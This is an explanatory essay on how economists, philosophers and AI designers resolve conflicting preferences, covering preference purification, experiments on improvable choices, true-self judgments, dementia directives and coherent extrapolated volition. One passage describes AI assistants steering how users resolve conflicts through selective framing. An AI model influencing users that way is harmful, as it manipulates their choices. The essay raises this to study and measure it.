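Infante and colleagues think that purification tacitly assumes each person has a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology. If the shell distorts what the inner agent wants, an economist can hope to remove the distortion and find the agent's true preferences. They object that psychologists have found no such agent, that coherent choices need a psychological explanation as much as incoherent ones do, and that slow, careful thinking does not necessarily produce a complete ranking.

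Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, who takes whichever dessert, cake or fruit, is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he too may feel drawn to the dessert at the front, and they see no principle of reasoning he would break by taking it. He could force himself to form a fixed preference, but the cafeteria manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

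The statistician Leonard Savage repaired a contradiction of his own in the 1950s. He considered four gambles, which he later described as draws from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

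Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences cannot both fit expected utility theory, which he had helped to found. If *u* is the value he puts on each prize, the first preference requires 0.11 *u*($500,000) to be greater than 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. This is because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay (see the table), and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever gamble he picks.

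Savage then asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues find nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct repair. Savage trusted his feelings about the new question more than his feelings about the old ones. Someone who was surer of preferring gamble 4 could have satisfied the theory just as well by switching to gamble 2. Someone who did not already accept the theory would have had no reason to switch.

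Purifying a person's preferences doesn't require an inner agent if rationality concerns how her attitudes fit together rather than how she arrived at them. On a procedural view, a preference is rational if it comes from correct reasoning, so purification seems to need something inside the person that reasons correctly. On a structural view, she is rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences meet certain requirements, such as transitivity. Her purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes met these requirements and otherwise changed as little as possible. These preferences need not already exist in her head. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, similarly describes purified preferences as an account of what matters most to a person, which she can confirm or dispute.

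This answers the psychological objection, but there is often more than one smallest repair, as with a cycle of three options. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, and intends to have the cake. She could become consistent by choosing the fruit or by giving up her intention to stay healthy, and each repair changes one attitude. A defender of purification can break the tie by saying that health is generally good for people. That belief is sensible, but using it imports a value judgment unless she also accepts it as the tiebreaker. The Cornell procedure has an advantage here because it leaves the choice of repair to the person.

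Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. They discuss a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, using inconsistent answers the patient once gave to a survey. Han Bleichrodt and two other economists proposed a statistical method for this, which estimates how far the patient's answers depart from expected utility theory because they give too much weight to losses or to some probabilities, and removes those departures. Infante and colleagues reply that the patient was not wrong about the probabilities, because the survey stated them. The doctor could still use the method to make the answers consistent enough to work with, as long as she does not claim to have found what the patient really wanted.

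*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that economists' methods for inferring the preferences that should count differ mainly in the axiom they use. Some assume that these preferences do not depend on context, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle of deferring to people's own choices. The paper also presents an impossibility result for preference purification.

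### Three ways of identifying mistakes

An adviser might avoid the dispute about inner agents by finding direct evidence that a choice was a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. It calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's aims and could calculate perfectly would choose differently. It prefers this word to "mistake" because a rough shortcut can be sensible for someone who wants to save effort.

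In their main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. One choice might be between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average value in half of these choices and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take the sure amount half the time. In the version of the experiment that the researchers analyse most closely, people took the sure amount 74% of the time.

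Other choices multiplied both chances by 0.2, giving, for example, a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. Expected utility theory implies that this should not change which option a person prefers, but people chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often. Economists call this the common ratio effect. The three methods disagree about whether the caution and the ratio effect are errors:

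| Method | Sign that a choice is improvable | Verdict on the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization assessment | The person misdescribes the options | Misunderstanding does not explain them |
| Decision confidence | She reports low confidence in her choice | Choices that lack them are the suspect ones |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in similar tasks where it is clearly wrong | They are errors |

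For the characterization assessment, people filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the amount it paid. They got 11% of the tables wrong. They took the sure amount more often when their tables were right than when they were wrong (75% against 67%), and the ratio effect was also larger (15 points against 8), so confusion about the bags doesn't explain either pattern.

The other two methods can in principle detect more kinds of error. For decision confidence, people rated how sure they were of each choice from 0 to 100. For pattern matching, the researchers designed choices with no risk. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but people had to calculate it from a formula. One option might pay $23 and the other 0.8 × $30, which is $24. If people avoid the second option just as they avoid an 80% chance of $30, their caution about the gamble may come from trouble with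 the arithmetic rather than a dislike of risk.

An adviser could reach opposite conclusions about the same client depending on the method he used. With pattern matching, he would ignore her caution and recommend whatever paid more on average. If he relied on decision confidence instead, he would ignore the choices she was unsure about and conclude she was even more cautious than her full record suggested.

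Bernheim and colleagues then investigated what the two broader methods measure. When asked to explain low confidence, many people did not mean that they might have chosen badly. Some worried about bad luck, some thought the options were almost equally good, and some were unsure what should matter to them. In pattern matching, people often mistook the tasks without risk for gambles. When the researchers looked only at riskless tasks that people had understood, or made the absence of risk more obvious, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the real gambles. The researchers attribute what remained in the riskless tasks to causes that do not imply errors about real gambles.

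This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that the caution was a preference. The characterization assessment missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the risk-free tasks, even though anyone who had filled in the table correctly only had to see which of two amounts was larger. It may miss many errors about gambles too. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the other two methods, in their present form, cannot make up for this shortcoming.

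They also doubt that evidence could ever show that someone has the wrong aims. People may say that a man who drinks a lot of lemonade gives too little weight to his health. If he doesn't know the risks, or has never thought about what diabetes would be like, an adviser can tell him. If he knows all this and still thinks the lemonade is worth it, no further fact shows that he is mistaken. The same applies to a student who understands an axiom and decides to break it.

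### When an AI runs the procedure

The Cornell sessions took about an hour on average, and Benjamin and colleagues think their procedure is probably too long and complicated for ordinary financial advice. An AI assistant could make it practical by noticing conflicts in what a person has already said and asking about the few that affect a decision.

Software that imposed transitivity from the start would have to decide for people how to break each cycle in their preferences, which would defeat the purpose of asking them. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that an adviser could impose it because nearly all their students ended up with transitive choices, but those students chose how to break the cycles themselves. An AI also can't save time by trusting the answers a person gives in the clearest format. The researchers found no format in which first choices predicted the final ones well enough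 for that, and students did not tend to revise toward their choices in the simpler formats.

A conversation also gives an adviser more influence than a fixed set of screens. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour with each of a group of business executives, discussing the axioms their choices had violated, and then let them revise. Most of their choices satisfied the axioms either initially or after the discussion. Several later researchers dropped the discussion because they worried that the experimenter had unintentionally steered the executives. A chatbot that helps someone think through a contradiction reintroduces this discussion. It picks which conflict to raise, describes both sides, and replies when the person hesitates.

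Experiments in 2026 found that language models can shift their users' moral inclinations. People may be especially easy to influence when they have just learned that two of their preferences conflict, since they may be looking for a reason to drop one. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants her savings to be safe, but has put most of them into shares. The assistant points out the conflict and adds that cautious investors often miss out on growth. She keeps the shares and says her wish for safety was a mistake. If the assistant had instead mentioned people who lost half their savings just before retiring, she might have sold the shares and said that buying them was the mistake. Either way, she would have made the final decision and sincerely endorsed it.

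The Constructive Alignment proposal treats preferences as something people form while interacting with an AI. If the woman had no settled view about risk before the conversation, there is no earlier preference to check the result against, so it makes little sense to ask which assistant discovered what she wanted. We can still ask whether she knew what the assistant was doing, heard the case for both repairs, and could have left the conflict unresolved. Someone also has to choose these standards for the conversation.

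Developers can at least measure the assistant's influence on how people resolve their conflicting preferences. They could randomly assign people with the same conflict to assistants that use different wording or different models, and see whether the groups end up with different preferences. If they do, the assistant is helping to shape those preferences. Benjamin and colleagues also suggest asking people whether they want to change a revised answer back to the original, which would show whether they accept any change a program offers.

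Repeating the question later would also help. Among the students who came back to the laboratory, the rate of conflicts had risen from 11% to 15% within a few weeks. An assistant that moves someone's pension as soon as she revises her answer acts when its influence on her is most recent. If the decision can wait, the assistant could ask her again in a month, without reminding her of what she decided.

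## True-self judgments about which conflicting desire is really the person's

Asking people to resolve their own contradictions works only if they are able and willing to do it. A patient with advanced dementia may not understand the question, and a smoker may refuse to give up either her craving or her wish to be rid of it. Relatives, doctors and advisers then often ask which desire comes from the person's true self, and treat the other as a symptom, a habit or somebody else's influence. Recommender systems that follow people's stated ideals rely on a similar idea.

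The method lets a resolver override one of a person's desires while still claiming to follow her wishes. That claim is only as reliable as the resolver's way of identifying which desire is really hers.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in a 1971 article about free will. He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants to stay off it, and who wants to act on the desire to stay off it. Frankfurt called this further desire a second-order volition. When the addict gives in to the craving, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same two conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

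If second-order volitions mark the true self, a resolver should help the unwilling addict quit. The wanton's conflict remains unresolved, because nothing in his attitudes favours either side. This test is attractive because the tiebreaker comes from the person, so a resolver can apply it without having an opinion about drugs.

But a second-order desire is only another desire, and it is not obvious why it should represent what the whole person wants. A hypnotist could implant one. A woman whose parents taught her that ambition is ugly may wish she did not want a promotion, and that wish may be less her own than the ambition is. She may also wish she were less ashamed of herself, and then the AI has to decide which level of desire to treat as hers.

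Sometimes neither side seems to be the real one. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) collects reactions to an example from the philosopher Joshua Knobe about Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement who struggled with his homosexual desires. Under Frankfurt's test, Pierpont's true self would lie in his wish to be rid of those desires, but many people would say it lies in the desires. The writer Noah Millman bet that Pierpont would say the real him was the one in conflict, since the desires and the repression both came from him.

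### Where observers see the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) examined how people make these judgments about others. In their first study, 130 participants read about strangers who had changed. For example, a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now treated them with respect, or the reverse. Each participant read about four moral improvements, four moral deteriorations and four neutral changes, such as switching from a Mac to a PC. They said whether each change came from the man's "true self", his "surface self" (the things he had learned from society or others) or neither. They also rated how true he now was to the deepest aspects of his being. On both measures, participants saw more of the true self in improvements than in deteriorations.

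The second study, with 201 participants, used changes that divide people politically. Four went in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion, and four in a liberal direction, for example from sexism to egalitarianism. Participants saw more of the true self in the changes that matched their own politics.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans after reviewers had approved their plan. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation in answers that a factor explains, after excluding variation explained by other factors.

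| Effect on true-self judgments | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change (forced choice) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good, bad or neutral change (rating) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first two effects shrank but remained large. The political effect, barely detectable in the original, became the largest of the three. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated liberal changes 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives rated liberal changes 5.57 and conservative changes 6.63. Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independents, which may have left purer groups of liberals and conservatives. But this explains little of the increase, because the effect was almost the same (0.34) when they placed all 803 participants on a scale from conservative to liberal.

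The tendency to see the true self as good has limits. In the replication, participants traced 68% of improvements to the true self, but also 54% of deteriorations. The gap was wider for alcoholism, at 65% for overcoming it and 35% for falling into it. For a boss who changed, the forced choice showed the reverse, with 44% for a change for the better and 59% for a change for the worse. Some participants complained that the stories did not explain why anyone had changed. Without that information, participants may have relied on their own values more than a friend or relative would.

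A third study by Newman and colleagues came closer to the resolver's problem because the conflict was within one man at one time. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes two versions of the study. In one, the man had a strong desire to sleep with other men but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong. In the other, he felt a strong distaste for homosexual behaviour but believed, on reflection, that it was perfectly acceptable. Participants said whether his belief was part of his true self.

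Someone who identifies the true self with reflection should say yes in both versions, and someone who identifies it with raw feeling, as some novelists and poets have done, should say no in both. Liberals tended to say yes to the accepting belief and no to the disapproving one, and conservatives tended to do the opposite. Each group's answers followed its own values, which suggests that a resolver's morality affects the result. Lee and Feldman left this study out of their replication, partly because it touched on religion, so the replicated evidence is about people who change over time.

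Belief in a good true self might be limited to optimists or to Americans. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*. They measured misanthropy in 280 Americans by asking how much they agreed with statements such as that people will take advantage of you if you do not watch out. The more misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed man would return to his bad behaviour, but misanthropy had no detectable effect on where they saw the true self. Even the roughly 40 most misanthropic participants rated improvements as truer to the self than deteriorations (5.92 versus 4.10 on a nine-point scale).

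De Freitas and colleagues then gave the original vignettes to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. All four groups favoured the good changes, with effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.38 on the forced choice, and the gap between good and bad changes did not differ significantly between countries. The participants outside the United States came from universities, and the vignettes mostly described changes that almost everybody judges alike. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman expect cultures with different moral views to agree that the true self is good but to identify it with different desires. If they are right, an AI system that learned to make these judgments from people in one country would apply that country's morality to users elsewhere.

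### Reversing the conflict

Frankfurt's test and an observer's morals usually favour the same desire, because the desires people wish away are often bad ones. To separate the two, Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, reverses the addiction case. In the usual version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed version, she has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could get over it and join her friends who use the drug. Her second-order preference now favours heroin, but Knobe argues that people still think her true self wants to stay off it.

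He gives no figures for Sandra, but he and Erica Roedder had tested a similar pair of stories about a man named Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discrimination and wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels drawn to equality and wishes he didn't. Participants tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination and that the second Jim did value equality. They were willing to count a feeling among his values, against his own considered view, if they approved of the feeling. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe reused the stories and found that people's beliefs about Jim's true self helped explain the difference.

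Knobe also describes a conflict in which neither desire is morally better. Sandra is a student who stays up at night reading about subject A, but whenever she thinks about it she concludes that she should study B, and she wishes she could stop wanting A. Knobe reports that most people see the desire for A as the desire of her true self. If so, when morality doesn't favor either desire, people lean toward the one the person rejects, which goes further than giving second-order preferences too little weight.

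All this concerns how people use the idea of a true self, and a follower of Frankfurt could reply that they use it badly. But a resolver who strictly applied Frankfurt's test would have to help the reversed Sandra overcome her aversion to heroin, which hardly anyone would do. The obvious reason to refuse is that heroin would harm her, and that reason would be just as good if the aversion were not part of her true self. A resolver who says that the aversion is the real Sandra is therefore presenting a judgment about harm as a finding about who she is.

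Developers could use the same reversal to test an AI system, describing a conflict to it twice and swapping which desire the person feels and which she endorses on reflection. If the system favours the same desire both times, its answer depends on the content of the desire, but if its answer switches, it depends on which desire she endorses.

### A patient who contradicts her directive

In 1993 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a patient with serious and permanent dementia who seemed happy. Suppose that years earlier she wrote an advance directive, a document stating what medical care she would want if she could no longer decide. In it she refused treatment for any fatal illness she might get after developing dementia. She now has an illness that will kill her if untreated, and she tells her doctors that she wants treatment.

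Dworkin would follow the earlier instruction. According to Carter, who criticises his view in *Still There*, Dworkin thought that people in the later stages of dementia can no longer reflect on how the overall shape of their lives affects the value of those lives, so their present wishes are not authentic. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) uses Frankfurt to argue, similarly, that the earlier self should usually prevail, particularly when the patient can no longer form second-order volitions and so cannot meaningfully repudiate her former values.

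Frankfurt's test doesn't seem to support this conclusion. Dogs and small children are wantons too, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* points out, and we do not ignore what they want. If Margo has no preference about her own desires, the test doesn't establish whether her desire for treatment is foreign to her. The case for the directive then has to rest on the authority of a preference she held years ago.

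Most non-philosophers seem to approach the case differently. Brian Earp and three colleagues (2023) told participants about Robin, who had developed dementia, lost the capacity to make medical decisions and now seemed content. She also had a disease that was easy to treat but would kill her if untreated. Some participants read that she had signed a directive refusing treatment in these circumstances, and others read only about her lifelong values. All participants said whether she was still her true self and whether doctors should treat her.

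The directive affected both judgments, but the overwhelming majority of participants who thought Robin was still her true self set it aside, according to *New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making* (Toomey, 2022). Those who thought she was not were divided, and followed it more often. Toomey (2021) had found something similar in a survey of 235 older Americans, supplemented with interviews. Respondents tied the right to make decisions mostly to remaining oneself, and less to how well one's mind worked. Toomey concludes that the law, which looks at a person's mental functioning when she decides, does not match common intuitions.

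The law may have reason not to rely on true-self judgments, because a test of whether a patient understands her illness and can weigh the options depends less than they do on whether the doctor approves of her choice. Strohminger and colleagues report that relatives of patients with degenerative brain diseases judged whether someone was still the same person almost entirely by whether her moral capacities had survived. The relatives thought frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages those capacities, changed people more deeply than Alzheimer's disease. If doctors deferred more to patients who still seemed like their true selves, a patient who had become forgetful but stayed kind would keep more say over her treatment than one who had become rude.

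### Deciding for oneself and for others

In these experiments, participants decided for somebody else. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 to imagine a stranger, their best friend or themselves with Alzheimer's disease in old age. In every case, the patient's current wish about a treatment was the opposite of her earlier one. The treatment would cause some discomfort but had a good chance of curing an otherwise fatal illness.

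| | Stranger | Best friend | Oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient had refused treatment, now wants it** | | | |
| Follow the present wish | 78% | 77% | 59% |
| Still the true self | 75% | 70% | 51% |
| **Patient had wanted treatment, now refuses it** | | | |
| Follow the present wish | 64% | 63% | 54% |
| Still the true self | 59% | 62% | 53% |

In every case, most participants followed the present wish, but they were more willing to overrule their own future selves than anyone else. Those deciding for themselves had stated the earlier preference minutes before and may have wanted to stick to it. This can't fully explain the difference, because participants had also just stated a preference on their friend's behalf, yet they followed the friend's present wish about as often as a stranger's.

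Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know the reasons behind their own preferences and can see how far a future self would depart from them, but may presume that another person's true self has survived. *A qualitative study of true self judgments, epistemic access, and medical decision-making* supports this. When explaining their judgments about other people, participants more often relied on rules of thumb, such as assuming that an expressed preference is authentic.

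The true-self judgments also varied with what the patient wanted. Two strangers had lost the same abilities, but 75% of participants saw the true self in the one who wanted to live and 59% in the one who refused treatment. The researchers described the first as generally happy and the second generally depressed, so participants may have thought depression was distorting the second patient's wishes. Or they may have found it easier to recognise a true self that wanted what they thought best.

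Another result supports the same conclusion. When the patient now wanted treatment, participants who saw her true self in her were more likely to grant it, whether or not she was a stranger. When she now refused treatment, participants who made that judgment were more likely to respect her refusal only if she was a stranger. If people followed a wish because it came from the true self, they should do so for refusals as well as requests. Some participants may have first decided that the patient should live, and then judged whether they saw her true self in her.

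### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

In many legal systems, someone deciding for an incapacitated patient should choose what the patient would have chosen. Relatives find this hard. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and two colleagues found that representatives predicted patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various conditions, then use characteristics such as age and sex to predict what a particular patient would choose. In 2024 Earp, Wendler and others proposed a personalised version. They would train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions, and use it to predict what she would want now.

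The survey version requires no judgment about anyone's true self, but it predicts that a patient wants what people like her typically want. The personalised version can capture what is unusual about her, but its designers have to decide which of her writings to use. If they leave out everything she wrote after the onset of dementia, they treat her later self as a poor guide to what she wants. If they include it, the prediction moves toward her present wishes. They face the same choice with messages she wrote during a severe depression or before a religious conversion.

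A patient's earlier statements may contradict each other. For example, she may have written that she would rather die than live in a nursing home, and later written to a friend about how content her mother was in one. If a doctor asks the model which statement is more like her, it may favour the one that sounds more admirable, because it learned from text by people who make that kind of judgment. This is unconfirmed, but developers could test for it by swapping the two statements, as in Knobe's reversal.

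Better prediction cannot settle a case like Margo's. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance that she would have refused treatment when she was well. More data might raise the figure to 99%, but she would still be asking for treatment. Designers who train a predictor to estimate what a patient would have wanted when well have sided with the earlier self, unless the doctors treat the prediction as only one consideration.

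### Whether the bias makes the method useless

True-self judgments can be informative even though observers project their own values onto them. A relative may know that a man's sudden wish to give away his savings began when he started a new drug, and that he had never wanted anything like it before. This is evidence about him, whatever the relative thinks of generosity. An AI can also consult observers with different values. If liberals and conservatives agree about which of someone's desires is the real one, party politics probably didn't decide their judgment, though it may still reflect a moral view that they share and the person rejects.

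Asking the person herself avoids more of the problem. People also judge their own true selves favorably, rating them 83 out of 100 for goodness and 15 for badness in Lee and Feldman's study. But when a smoker says that the real her wants to quit, the value behind the judgment is hers, so a resolver who relies on it adds no outside values. Her answer may still depend on when she is asked. She is usually reflective when she fills in a questionnaire in the morning, and she might answer differently at midnight with a cigarette in her hand. Someone like Pierpont might say that both desires are really his, in which case this method won't resolve the conflict.

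A defender could also deny that there is any bias. In a passage that The Dish quotes, Knobe says that the ordinary idea of the true self involves "a kind of value judgment" about which lives are worth living. He has since pointed out that people treat other things the same way. For example, they think the one valuable idea in a rambling academic paper is what the paper is really about. On this view, the liberals and conservatives who disagreed about the man torn over homosexuality were disagreeing about morality. Neither group made a mistake about his psychology, and each applied the idea of a true self correctly given its own moral views.

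This may well be the right account of what people mean, but it undermines the main reason for looking for the true self, which is to choose between conflicting desires without imposing a view of what is good. The judgment about the true self already contains such a view. A doctor who says that the real Margo would want to live should be able to say instead that Margo ought to live, and give reasons. Her family can then argue with those reasons, which is difficult when the doctor claims to know who she is.

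The resolver could still identify the true self with what is morally good, but use the person's own standard of goodness. For the man who believes homosexuality is wrong, this would favour his belief over his desire, much as Frankfurt's test does. It would also raise the same worry, that he may have absorbed the standard from people who made him ashamed.

### Naming the governing self in advance

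A person can foresee some of these conflicts and say beforehand which of her selves should prevail. An advance directive normally lists treatments, but it could also say what doctors should do if she later seems to want something else. One person might write, "If I am content and ask for treatment, give it to me, whatever I wrote above." Another might tell doctors to follow her original instructions even then.

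No default would suit everyone. In Toomey and colleagues' experiment, among participants who did not want treatment but imagined later asking for it, 59% would follow the later wish and 41% the earlier one. A form could describe a few situations, such as being happy and asking for treatment or being distressed and refusing it, and let people answer for each. It could also distinguish between kinds of decision, since the older people Toomey surveyed wanted to keep control of intimate matters further into dementia than control of other matters.

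A clause that lets the later self's wishes prevail is fairly easy to justify, because the directive and the patient then agree. A clause that tells doctors to ignore those wishes is harder to justify, because the earlier self wrote it, and whether the earlier self may bind the later one is the question in dispute. Doctors who follow it against the pleas of a patient who cannot remember writing it still need a reason to think it binds her. Her signature at least shows that she foresaw the conflict and took a side, whereas with an ordinary directive others have to guess.

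People with less permanent conflicts can also give instructions in advance, at lower risk. A smoker could tell an assistant to refuse late-night requests to order cigarettes, and cancel the instruction the next morning if she regrets it. People who restrict someone else's choices for her own good often have no such instruction from her. Margo could not have cancelled hers once her dementia was advanced, so she would have needed to revisit it soon after her diagnosis, when she could still decide and knew more about the illness.

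## Coherent extrapolated volition and what people would want if they knew more

Advance instructions help only with conflicts that someone foresees. For other conflicts, a resolver can use idealization, which means asking what the person would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), is the most ambitious plan of this kind. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the wishes they would share. The plan covers everyone alive, but the AI would have to begin with individuals, whose own wishes often conflict with each other.

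### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A does what he says without helping him. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition". Getting from Fred's decision to his volition takes only a small step, because it corrects one belief and Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. Even so, his volition does not settle what the friend should do. She could tell him where the diamond is, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake.

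Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and that someone asks him how to program a superintelligence. Fred would need years of education to answer. Depending on how those years went, he would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the men he could become. The AI therefore needs a procedure for getting from the actual Fred to a better-placed one. Yudkowsky gives four conditions:

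| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| Thought faster | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way with another week's thought |
| Were more the people they wished they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody |
| Had grown up farther together | People change one another's minds, so the AI should not model each of them deciding alone in a padded cell |

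Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect his mind would find that this reason is an excuse for hatred, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the idea. It would therefore leave the killing out of his volition. Like Frankfurt's test, this approach considers which desires Fred wants to have, but it also predicts how those wants would change. Fred's wish to be free of hatred began with a myth about becoming a being of pure energy, and the AI expects the wish to grow stronger even after he stops believing the myth. Such predictions partly answer the worry that a hypnotist could implant a second-order desire, since a person might lose the implanted desire after learning about the hypnotist.

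### Where the AI acts and where it holds back

Yudkowsky describes three reasons to distrust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, while his wish to spare Steve is at a medium distance because he would need a lot of persuading. At a long distance, the wish makes no sense to the present person. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow.

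The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It weighs how firm and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a firm, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It also needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. The forecast about cheesecake would not justify urging people to eat more of it, but it would probably justify stopping someone from destroying the world's supply.

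The word "coherent" describes the wishes the AI may act on. Where people's wishes are not coherent, the AI holds back. It leaves their options open when the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts itself down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the project should fail visibly and do no harm.

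Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that includes a note signed by Yudkowsky, applies the idea to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer her all three at once and see which she picks, measure which she enjoys most, or let her choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It could also predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. If that prediction varies wildly with how the AI explains the problem to her, Arbital recommends using one of the other three methods.

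This advice is sensible for choosing a pizza, but it doesn't resolve the cycle by itself. She might pick onions from the full menu but enjoy mushrooms most, so the topping would depend on which method was used. Relying on the fallback also means accepting that what she would want if she knew more can depend on how she came to know it.

### How Yudkowsky came to regard the plan

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap the plan the following year, and he meant it only as a first procedure that humanity could use to choose a better one. Arbital still describes it as the ideal task for a superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident they can give it a very complicated goal. But it advises against trying this with the first such AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead. It also notes that even terms such as "know more" seem value-laden.

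In the note, added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes. Under this method, representatives of everyone bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. A 1% risk of hell then cancels out the value of heaven, so the rule for failed negotiations could let the cruel minority demand nearly everything in return for a deal. Yudkowsky adds that attempting the plan was probably never a good move for humans of ordinary intelligence, however long they deliberated.

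### Ideal advisors and Enoch's watch

Philosophers had long defended similar views about individuals. Richard Brandt (1979) tied a person's good to the desires she would keep after confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Peter Railton (1986) defined her good as what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. Michael Smith (1994) gave a related account of reasons for action, basing them on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. According to subjectivists, the desires of this idealized self make things good for her, rather than just providing evidence of what is good for her.

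David Enoch argued in 2005 that if desires create value, there is no reason to idealize them. It makes sense to repair a watch because the time does not depend on the watch, and a repaired watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and there would be no reason to repair it. Correcting desires would likewise make sense if it helped us find something that was already valuable, but then desires would not be what creates value.

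A subjectivist could answer that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch thought this answer was not enough, because it adjusts the theory to reach conclusions that people already accept on other grounds. He also wasn't persuaded by the fact that people try to imagine their options fully before trusting their desires, because he thought they do this out of an implicit belief in values that exist independently of them. He conceded that his argument leaves room for someone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

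Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the facts that idealization tracks are facts about what the options are like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can do all this without knowing which flavour should win. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she falsely imagines, which is nothing like the one she would get.

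This seems right about Fred's box and about the marriage, but it justifies idealizing a person only as far as she needs to see her options accurately. It gives the tester no reason to make the taster kinder. And for some options an accurate view may be impossible. In earlier work, Sobel pointed out that nobody can compare all her possible first kisses, because after several she can no longer experience what a first one would have been like. Comparing life in a monastery with life as a parent raises the same difficulty, since each would change the person comparing them.

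### More facts or a better character

Having more facts and reasoning validly are procedural conditions, because they improve how someone reaches her view without specifying the character or values she should end up with. "Wiser" and "kinder" are substantive conditions, because nobody can apply them without already having a view about what wisdom or kindness is.

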